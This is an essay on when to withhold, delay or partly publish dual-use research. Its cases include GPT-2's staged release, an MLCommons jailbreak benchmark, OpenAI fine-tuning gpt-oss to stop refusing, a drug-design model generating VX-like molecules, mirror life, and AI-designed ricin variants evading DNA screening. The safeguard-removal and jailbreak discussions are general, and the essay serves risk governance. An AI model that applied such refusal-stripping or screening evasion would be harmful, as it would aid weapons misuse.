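| Can they spread the fix? | Yes, automatic updates reach most users | Slowly, because people have to make and deliver a drug or vaccine | Not to copies that people have already downloaded |

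The case for publishing is strongest for the software bug. Attackers would probably have found it anyway, so they would learn little from the paper, and one update protects nearly everyone. The biological vulnerability is worse for defenders in almost every respect, though laboratory work is difficult, which limits how many people can exploit the vulnerability while defenders develop a countermeasure.

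A weakness in an open-weight model can be as easy to exploit as a software bug, and the fix may be as incomplete as the response to a virus. When the developer publishes a safer version, honest users may switch to it, but a misuser can keep the old one. Publishing the weakness can still help the developer avoid the same mistake next time. It can also warn potential targets, such as a bank that needs better checks against fraud. Their own precautions are the only defence left against the copies already in circulation.

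A model that runs only on its developer's servers is closer to ordinary software, because the developer can change it for every user at once. But if other companies' models have the same weakness, telling one developer about it protects only that developer's users.

### Why computer security's habit does not carry over

Researchers who find a software flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maker first. They defend disclosure by arguing that attackers will find the flaw anyway, that defenders need to know about it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe found AI researchers repeating all three arguments. The team behind Grover, a 2019 model that writes fake news articles, used them to justify publishing it. The title of *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) also borrows from computer security, where a "zero-day"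 is a flaw that the maker has had no time to fix.

These arguments assume that defenders can fix the problem easily. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt this for much AI misuse, because it often exploits how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can remove.

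Attackers can train their systems against a detector, which weakens the common reply that defenders can use AI to detect AI. When the Grover team filtered out the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. To catch the fake executive, a telephone company might have had to monitor everyone's calls, and it would have flagged many real conversations.

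Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They don't estimate the fraction, and their examples mostly involve machines that imitate people, whereas safety researchers now often study weaknesses in the models themselves. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the old practice of telling the developer about a weakness before publishing it makes good sense.

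### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a passage coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training).

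OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing as possible misuses. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It was unsure whether it had made the right decision and called it an experiment, arguing that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publication.

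In May OpenAI adopted staged release and went on to publish three larger versions.

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | It feared misuse of the full model at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
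| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

OpenAI also gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's articles. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the model's better articles for the test. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies.

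Detection turned out to be difficult. OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector would have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the one it released in November caught about 95% of the full model's text. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time would catch 9,500 of those, but would also flag 49,500 posts by people. At 99.9%, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag only 990. OpenAI published its detector to help other researchers, but conceded that doing so would also help people evade detection.

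In the surveys, people rated the full model 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI said that the small increase from the August version made it more inclined to release the full model. This is another example of the rising baseline problem, though OpenAI had kept the option of stopping.

### The replications

Other developers made their own release decisions before November. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover in May. They published its code but at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it, then released it to everyone some months later. Connor Leahy, a student, built his own version of the full GPT-2 and decided not to release it. His decision was discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. The company Hugging Face also held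 back a large model.

In August, two master's students at Brown University released a replication of the full model, at least two months before OpenAI released the original. Neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of its tests. The students estimated the cost at about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that withholding the model was pointless because so many other people could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

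Work that others had already published helped the students a good deal. They adapted the code for Grover, which its creators had released to aid defence, and used a text-encoding tool that OpenAI had released with its small models. They rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description of how it had chosen web pages. Each piece was fairly harmless alone, but together they made the withheld model much easier to reproduce.

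### What critics and supporters said

Many prominent researchers objected to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, cite the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding it was either futile or a way to get publicity. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, supported publication for contradictory reasons. He first criticised OpenAI, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a similar model in full, he said that they were dangerous and should be released so that researchers could guard against misuse.

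Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, complained that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw for only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. A month is a sensible delay when a company can fix the flaw in that time, but nobody had a fix for convincing fake text that would be ready within a month.

Supporters mostly thought the field needed to discuss when to withhold models. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that people disagreed about three separate things: how dangerous the model was, whether withholding it would work, and whether much more dangerous models were coming soon. OpenAI's case relied heavily on the claim that such models were coming soon. Someone could therefore think GPT-2 was harmless and still approve of withholding it as practice for later models.

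In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, invited researchers to a dinner where they acted as a review panel for imaginary discoveries. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, report an informal survey of 20 of them. Some thought openness was nearly always best, some favoured review before publication, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that any restrictions should be the same across the field.

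### What a delay is worth

We can't tell from the absence of known misuse whether delaying GPT-2's release worked. The delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very useful to people who wanted to misuse it. OpenAI could not settle this through monitoring, because a developer can't see what people do with a model on their own computers, and OpenAI said that it could not be aware of every threat.

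The second explanation looks more likely in hindsight. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, reviewed the episode five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later and with much better models. In 2019 he and his colleagues had imagined what an evil version of OpenAI would do, but very few such organisations existed. Misuse became common only once people could use AI through a simple website. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, OpenAI had overestimated how many attackers could apply what it was withholding. Clark also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its list, though its study of fake news articles was a useful exception.

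The delay did keep a model of that size out of public hands for about six months, longer than the critics predicted, given how many groups could have ended it. By August more than five groups had replicated GPT-2, but none had released the full-sized model. People who can reproduce a result do not always publish it, and a request from the original researchers may persuade some of them to wait, but the delay ended once one capable group disagreed.

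Withholding the model may even have encouraged people to copy it. Clark suspects that there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. This is a guess, though the Brown students subtitled their post "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

Falling training costs would eventually have let others train GPT-2 themselves, even if it had never been released. Clark estimates that training it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. At that average rate, the cost would have more than halved during the nine-month staged release. Willison (2024) noted in *28th May 2024* that anyone could by then train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20. A developer can delay access to a model like this but can't count on preventing it permanently.

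Delaying publication is therefore most useful when defenders have a specific task to finish. Leibowicz and colleagues recommend asking how much time the defences need and whether a few organisations could implement them. A software company with a month's warning can often finish its repair. During the nine-month delay of GPT-2, OpenAI and, from May, its partners learned a good deal about the model, but nobody had a reliable detector by the end, and OpenAI released the model anyway. If GPT-2 had been as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the delay would have postponed the harm but not reduced it much.

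Leaks can also end a planned delay early. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, while serious research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks to years.

### A disclosure rule from 2026

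MLCommons, an industry group that publishes tests of AI systems, has recently applied similar reasoning to its own results. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) reported how well eight open-weight models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. They consider whether a piece of information "merely documents a weakness" or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources someone would need to exploit it. They also consider how severe the weakness is, whether it affects other models, and whether anyone can patch it, which nobody can do centrally for these eight models.

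The researchers published an overall grade for each model and the average result across all models for each type of harm. They withheld the prompts, the code and each model's results for each type of harm. Someone planning misuse could use those results to choose which model to download, even though they contain no instructions.

Maple and colleagues plan to publish more detailed results on some subjects than on others. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. For child sexual exploitation, experts told them that results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, so they plan to publish those once they can report margins of error. They are waiting because their automated judge still makes too many mistakes, and a wrong result on this subject could do a lot of damage. The two sets of results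 would be similar in form, but Maple and colleagues could name defenders who would use the results on child sexual exploitation.

Because nobody can recall a published result, they judged each item by its worst realistic harm. This is stricter than the formula for added harm, which averages over all possible outcomes. It is a reasonable precaution when the worst outcome is a catastrophe and the probabilities are guesses. Applying it to every paper would favour secrecy too much, because almost any finding has an alarming worst case and withholding a warning can be just as harmful. Maple and colleagues limit this somewhat by asking whether attackers lack the information, or have it but lack the materials.

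The word "materially" still leaves a lot to judgment. MLCommons used only jailbreaks that other people had already described, but it had tested them and knew which ones worked. A full list of those that worked would have saved a misuser the effort of testing, although MLCommons could have argued that it added nothing to the baseline.

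## Deciding not to run or extend an experiment

A team that decides not to run an experiment creates no material that could later leak. MLCommons withheld its prompts, but they are still on its computers, where a thief or a careless employee could release them.

The disadvantage of not running or extending an experiment is that nobody learns how large the danger is. A team that withholds a finished result can still brief a developer, or publish once defences are ready. A team that stopped early can report only a suspicion, which can go uncorrected for years if it is wrong. If no other laboratory had tested the botulinum toxin reported in 2013, people would still think it was more dangerous than it is.

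### The test for extending a study

Before extending a study, a team can ask whether the next experiment would change anyone's decision or only make a danger they have already demonstrated easier to exploit.

The team should be able to say who in particular would decide differently, about what, and after which result. "Policymakers need better evidence" is not enough unless some policymaker is waiting for that evidence.

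If the team means to keep the result private, the comparison is:

value of the next experiment = (chance that it changes a decision × gain from the better decision) − (chance of a leak × harm from a leak)

If the team means to publish, the chance of a leak is simply 100%.

Suppose a team has bypassed the safeguards on one company's model and has told the company, which is working on a fix. The team is considering whether to try the method on other companies' models or refine it until it works nearly every time.

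| | Try it on other companies' models | Make it more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing a decision | 40% | 2% |
| Gain from the better decision | 1 life | 1 life |
| Chance of a leak | 5% | 5% |
| Harm from a leak | 1 life | 2 lives |
| Expected result | 0.35 lives saved | 0.08 lives lost |

The first follow-up is worth running because some of the other companies may not know they have a problem. The second would barely help the company, which is already repairing the weakness, but it would give a thief a better tool. But many researchers would run the second without thinking about it, because a higher success rate makes a more impressive paper and reviewers tend to ask for one.

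Whether to continue also depends on what the team is trying to show. Researchers who want to show that something is dangerous can stop once an attack convincingly succeeds. Those who want to show that it is safe need to try harder after a first failed attack, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

The right decision can change while a project is running. The US government's policy of July 2026 directs researchers to halt work that a review body has already approved if "the research or context changes" in a way that raises the risk. An experiment that was harmless in January may be risky by June if somebody has since released a tool that makes its result easier to apply.

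Rules that stop whole categories of research leave no room to weigh each experiment in this way. In 2025 the US government suspended 40 projects that might have involved dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspended projects also included some antibody research.

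### A drug-discovery model turned toward poisons

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that uses AI to design drugs. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked it to speak about how someone might misuse such software. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, decided to try this with their own software. It normally steers away from toxic molecules, but they set it to favour them and looked for substances similar to the nerve agent VX.

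The software produced about 40,000 candidates in under six hours. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. Ekins and Urbina wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They decided not to narrow down the list by computer or test any of the candidates.

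In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins explains that the team made none of the molecules and did not examine whether anyone could make the new ones. When commentators asked what the work was worth then, he replied that the software had rediscovered VX without being given its structure, which was "validation and a stopping point". He added that companies in his industry are under pressure to make and test the molecules their AI generates, so another firm might not have stopped.

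The team published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, acknowledging that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them. The researchers left out details of the method, and the journal's editors and reviewers then removed more. Ekins says they would never share the molecules, although people emailed to ask for them. Stopping and withholding the list limited the data hazard, but the idea hazard remained, and newspapers around the world reported the idea.

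Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the researchers were right to stop. Once they could show that the threat was real, "their obligation was not to push it any further." Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, doubted that they had shown this. Past programmes often failed to make what had looked possible in theory, and she thought it premature to regulate the software without better evidence. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the idea an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

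Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection is a problem for the test. If the missing evidence might have settled whether to regulate such software, the next experiment could have changed a decision. But a successful experiment would also have produced a short list of new poisons that work, which would be much more dangerous if leaked than a long list of guesses. The team could have obtained part of the evidence more safely by making and testing harmless drugs designed by the same software. If chemists can make most of those drugs, and the drugs behave as the software predicts, regulators should take its toxic designs more seriously.

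The first run is easier to defend than a second would have been. It led to a White House briefing and invitations from several government bodies, though an invitation doesn't mean that any decision changed. Ekins himself seems unsure about the first run. In later slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, he notes that publication got more people to engage with dual use, then asks, "but should it have even happened?" He now recommends assessing benefits and risks before starting. His team had not thought about misuse until it received the invitation that prompted the experiment, and it decided where to stop only after seeing the results.

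### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror versions, which may be useful as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body and provoke weaker immune responses, according to BBC Science Focus. Nobody has built a mirror cell, which would consist entirely of such molecules.

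In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded a $3 million grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy" mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Recipients of the grant later helped write the case against building them. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, two biochemists who had hoped to help create mirror life, were among those who changed their minds.

They made the case in December 2024 in a long technical report and a shorter article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* by Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and others (2024). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. Scientific American's *Creating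 ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports their recommendation that nobody try to create mirror bacteria unless evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The recommendation also covers bacteria with built-in safety features. Adamala had already stopped her own work on mirror cells. "We’re saying, ‘We’re not going to do it,’" she said in an interview that ZME Science quotes.

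There may be good reason to stop a project like mirror life even when it is far from completion. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts the first mirror organism ten to 30 years away. But taking one step at a time and watching for trouble, the usual approach, may fail here. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that there are few reliable early signs, and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. Most risky experiments produce, at worst, dangerous knowledge that someone still has to use, whereas the last experiment in this series would create the dangerous organism itself.

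Stopping early also sacrifices little, because no product depends on mirror cells and chemists can go on making mirror molecules without them. Biologists can study how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. These experiments could supply the reassuring evidence that Adamala and colleagues ask for, if it exists.

Some scientists disagree about the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported that one of them, Dr Perrin, thought the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the many drugs that might work against mirror bacteria. Others accept that there may be a danger but consider a moratorium premature. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* mentions researchers who question raising alarms so long before anyone knows whether mirror life is feasible. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher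 on mirror molecules, did not sign a later call in *Nature* for a moratorium, and the newsletter SNS describes him as the only leading researcher in the field who did not (*How Close Is Mirror Life Really?*, 2026).

Perrin may be right about the drugs, but drugs that cure patients would not protect forests, and the recommendation can already be revised if better evidence appears. The objection about timing is weaker. If researchers wait until mirror life is feasible, they will be asking laboratories to give up something they could make, and one laboratory may already have made it.

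By 2026 many organisations had expressed concern about mirror life, but few had made binding rules. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement against creating it unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

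The US government went further in July 2026, when it barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The ban appeared in a footnote. Banning privately funded work would require legislation, and 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against the research as of September.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a dangerous-sounding experiment that OpenAI chose to run. Before deciding whether to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, OpenAI deliberately made the larger model more dangerous. Companies had usually tested the version they planned to release, which refuses many dangerous requests. OpenAI went further because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

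The researchers imagined an attacker with good technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another to be as capable as possible in attacking computer systems.

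OpenAI's threshold was the "High" risk level for biology in its safety policy, which covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their worsened model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below that level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the worsened model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two were about equal. The worsened model was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

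The extra training made little difference to the model's ability to carry out computer attacks. In simulated networks, neither the gpt-oss models nor o3 succeeded without hints. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the results, but none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. More attempts made sense because a single failed attack would have been weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

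Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what was already public. The worsened model was generally better at biology than existing open-weight models. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than one leading Chinese model. They had not worsened the other models in the same way, so the true gap was probably smaller. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level, and the company released it.

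Wallace and colleagues described their training method only in general terms and did not release the worsened models. They argued that knowing how OpenAI had reached its decision would help readers more than an outline of the method would help attackers. This seems right, since people were already publishing "uncensored" versions of other open-weight models.

The experiment was clearly meant to inform a decision, and since nobody can reverse a release, there was good reason to investigate first. The phrase "worst case" is more doubtful, because the researchers list ways they may have underestimated the danger, including a fairly small training dataset and simple tools. Attackers will also be able to apply better methods from 2026 or 2030 to a model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, because it was judging its own product.

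Creating the worsened model was itself risky because someone could have stolen it. But the ordinary model was about to become public, and a capable thief could then have made something similar without breaking in. This argument fails for a closed model, because a stolen copy without safeguards might be far more useful than anything else the thief could get.

### Proxies

A researcher can sometimes learn something by studying a safer proxy instead of running a dangerous experiment. The best-known proxy in AI safety is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2024. The questions test knowledge close to the hazard, such as the background someone would need first, and the researchers removed the most sensitive items before publishing.

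The idea is that if a model doesn't know the surrounding subject, it probably can't help with the dangerous part either, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model with a high score may know the background and still be of little use to a misuser. Multiple-choice questions are also very different from laboratory work, where uplift trials have found much smaller effects than on written tests.

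A public proxy for a hazardous capability can also help people develop that capability. Wallace and colleagues included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training material they used to try to make gpt-oss more dangerous in biology. They were careful and had a good reason, but anyone else could download the same questions. A proxy that is closer to the hazard measures it better but is also less safe to publish.

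For this reason, some test-makers keep their questions off the public web. SecureBio does this with its virology test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI built a similar test for the gpt-oss study. It asked scientists to write down procedures they had used themselves that couldn't be found online, then kept the 52 best. Keeping questions private also means that a model can't have memorised the answers during training.

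When test questions are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes and depend on the owner to test new models. SecureBio's part of the gpt-oss study left out two of the three main open-weight competitors because they came out after SecureBio had finished. If the test had been public, readers could have quickly tested those two models themselves.

Proxy tasks work best when the researcher knows how they relate to the dangerous task. Hong and colleagues had participants work with a benign virus because the laboratory techniques are similar to those used with dangerous viruses. A stand-in for a mirror bacterium is harder to find because the danger comes from a whole organism that can grow and spread, which no single mirror molecule can do.

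### Leaving hazardous data out

A developer can also train the model without the data that would make it dangerous. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, an AI model released in 2025 and trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms. The developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but kept those that infect bacteria. The model made poor predictions about the excluded viruses, as they had hoped.

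Excluding the data made misuse harder, but a capable group could partly undo this by adding data back. Evo 2 is an open model, and later in 2025 James Black and colleagues trained it further on viruses that infect humans to test the safeguard. The model regained some of the missing ability, including with viruses that were not in the additional data, though its performance on one important task remained weak.

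The exclusion also hinders defenders, because a model with no information about human viruses can't help people design vaccines against them. Some risk also remains, since the methods may carry over from one kind of virus to another. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that after researchers used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, people worried that similar approaches might work for small viruses with pandemic potential. The exclusion was also voluntary. Researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, complain that developers often release biological models without even basic safety assessments.

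Results for language models are mixed. In the study *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed risky biological material from a model's training data. Fortune (2025) reports that the resulting safeguards were harder to remove than usual, with no noticeable loss in the model's general performance. OpenAI tried a milder measure, roughly halving the share of several biology data sets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biological ability.

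The two findings are compatible, because a model trained on half as much biology is still trained on a lot of it. Neither approach helps much if the model can search the web, since it can then look up whatever its developers left out of the training data. Some scientists would therefore also restrict who can obtain the most dangerous data.

### Why abandoned experiments are hard to see

It is hard to know how often AI safety researchers decide against a follow-up because it looks dangerous, since their papers seldom mention such decisions. A project that ends at the planning stage usually produces no paper. Researchers who stop halfway may prefer not to describe the next step, because doing so could draw attention to it (an attention hazard).

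When a paper lists experiments that the researchers didn't run, the reason may be unrelated to safety. Wallace and colleagues did not give other companies' models the same harmful training because, they write, "we do not have the capacity". They also did not try retraining gpt-oss on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, but they mention this only as a limitation of the study, so readers can't tell whether they thought it was too dangerous, thought it was too expensive or left it for later.

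When researchers don't report their decisions not to run or extend an experiment, restraint looks rarer than it is. A student who reads a hundred papers on attacking AI models will see only teams that went ahead, and may conclude that this is the norm. Ekins's account is valuable partly because he says where his team stopped and why. Other researchers could do the same in a sentence or two without describing the experiment. For example, they could write that they did not try to make an attack more reliable because the developer had already agreed to fix the weakness.

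### Leaving the field to less careful people

The usual objection to stopping is that if careful researchers withdraw, people who take fewer precautions will make the next discovery and may not warn anybody.

This argument is good when the careful group's result would help defenders prepare. OpenAI could be sure that other people would remove gpt-oss's safeguards once they had the model. Declining to run the experiment would have protected nobody, and OpenAI would have known less when it decided whether to release the model.

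Wanting a responsible laboratory to get there first is a poor reason to create mirror life because, as Kalra and colleagues point out, a mirror organism could cause a global catastrophe whoever created it. They recommend that the United States commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. They also expect countermeasures to help little. If a government started its own programme as a precaution, rivals might take that as a reason to start theirs.

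The objection also depends on less careful researchers being able to do the work without the careful ones. In many fields the careful researchers include some of the most skilled, and others rely on their methods, students and published results, as the Brown students did when they replicated GPT-2. According to the Congressional Research Service, creating mirror life would still take a lot of time and money, which will be harder to find if the field's leading scientists refuse to take part.

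Their refusal will not prevent the work forever. Scientists who support the restraint argue in Think Global Health that it has to become policy, because once the technology exists, it is hard to see how anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person. A laboratory that stops alone mainly gains time, and how much depends on how far behind the others are. If a careless group is only a month behind and developers could act on a warning, the careful group may do better to run the experiment and tell the developers privately.

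## Publishing part of a result: omission, delay and controlled access

A team that thinks its full result is too dangerous to publish can still publish part of it. It can leave out a method, report only totals, wait until the weakness is fixed, or give the full result only to vetted readers. Lewis and colleagues suspect that options between full openness and full secrecy may give defenders the largest advantage over misusers, and they want researchers to look for more of these options.

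### Leaving things out

Leaving out a detail works well when that detail supplies most of the uplift and defenders can manage without it, like the prompts in the invented example. Choosing the right detail is difficult. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle whose most hazardous piece is the one that is hardest to discover, because having it saves a misuser the most work. That piece may be a general technique or laboratory know-how, and it may not look alarming. A team could remove the name of a famous virus from its paper and leave in a technique that took two years to work out.

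Leaving something out late can also backfire, because a public argument about whether to release a paper, like the one over bird flu, draws attention to the dangerous information in it. A team that wants to omit something should do so before circulating a draft.

Another option is to report aggregate results and withhold the individual ones, as MLCommons did with its jailbreak tests. Readers still learn how large the problem is but can't look up the weakest target, though they can sometimes calculate it. Suppose a team reports that attacks succeed 30% of the time on average across eight models. A year later it drops one model and reports 26% for the other seven. If nothing else has changed, attacks on the missing model succeeded 58% of the time (8 × 30 − 7 × 26). Aggregate results also hide useful differences from honest readers, such as a hospital that wants to know which of the eight models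 to avoid.

### The botulinum toxin of 2013

Botulinum toxin is a bacterial poison that doctors treat with antitoxins. In 2013 scientists knew of seven types, A to G. Barash and Arnon then reported a strain of bacteria that seemed to make an eighth, which they called type H. In their tests, the antitoxins for the other seven types did not neutralise it. A companion paper reported that the new toxin's gene differed substantially from the known ones.

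Researchers who describe a new gene normally put its sequence in a public database, but this group asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* for permission to withhold it. The journal agreed because "no antitoxins as yet have been developed" against the new toxin. Someone intending harm could have used the sequence to obtain the toxin more easily than by other routes, and doctors would apparently have had no treatment for the victims.

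Other laboratories later received samples of the bacteria and tested the toxin. In 2016 they reported in the same journal that it was a hybrid, with some parts resembling type A and others type F, and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it. This removed the main reason for withholding the sequence, which is now public.

The omission could be temporary because the journal had given a reason that later tests could overturn. A team that withholds something can do the same by writing down what would lead it to publish, such as a working antitoxin or a repaired model. It should also name someone to check whether that has happened, since otherwise the material may stay secret only because nobody has reviewed the decision.

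The case also shows that withholding information can keep a mistake from being found. The alarm depended on two claims, that the gene was very different and that no antitoxin worked. Outsiders couldn't check either claim without the sequence or the bacteria. If specialists had seen the sequence, they might have noticed the resemblance to type A and retested the type A antitoxin sooner.

Lewis and colleagues quote a scientist named Keim, whose commentary accompanied the new tests. Keim accepted that scientists should reduce the risk of misuse, but thought they also had a duty to let others work on countermeasures. He added that it was unethical to hold back competitors for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". A laboratory that withholds a sequence for safety also keeps its rivals from working on it, so outsiders have trouble telling whether the motive is safety or self-interest.

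Lewis and colleagues think that at least limited disclosure might have been better here. Past weapons programmes struggled to spread even very lethal toxins, so the worst case was probably a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe. Lewis and colleagues would demand much stronger reasons for publishing something like the mousepox result. A few competent laboratories with samples eventually settled whether the toxin was treatable. If those laboratories had received the samples and the sequence in confidence before publication, the public might never have heard of an untreatable toxin.

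### Waiting for a repair

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the gene for a dangerous protein. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that this software missed many AI-designed variants of the toxin ricin. They worked only on computers, without making any of the proteins. As with a software bug, a small number of organisations could fix the weakness once they knew about it.

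According to The Tech (2025), the researchers sent their test sequences to four DNA synthesis companies while preparing for a workshop, and virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed screening. At the workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper. They showed it to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page on the work, lists this first report as an internal Microsoft document dated 27 October 2023.

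The researchers then copied a practice from computer security and set up an emergency response team of people who understood the threat and people who built the screening tools. In a 2025 Microsoft podcast, Wittmann said that all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix dealt with ricin but might have failed on other proteins, so the team tested the updated tools on altered versions of 72 proteins. In July 2024, the team told DNA synthesis companies worldwide, through their industry association, about the weakness and the updated software. The researchers released a preliminary version of the paper that December, and *Science* published the final one in October 2025.

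Deciding what to publish took much longer than the repair. Wittmann estimated that it took between a year and a half and nearly two years. Some of the experts the team consulted wanted full disclosure so that others could build on the work, while others wanted no details published. The team chose a compromise, but the journal's reviewers then asked for some of the details the team had withheld. The final paper includes much that the preliminary version left out.

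The delay until July 2024 clearly had a purpose, because the team was testing the repair and the companies did not yet have it. The later months are harder to justify as protection, because the preliminary paper had already announced the weakness and researchers who might have improved the screening tools were still waiting for the data. Wittmann and his colleagues say they hope the next team will be faster.

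Companies may also fail to adopt an available repair. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most DNA screening is still voluntary and that standards vary between companies. Publication adds risk mostly at companies that screen with old software, since a misuser could already order undisguised sequences from a company that doesn't screen at all. Even up-to-date software may not stay adequate for long. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience pointed out that the design tools in the study were already two years old, and he would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months.

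### Access for checked readers

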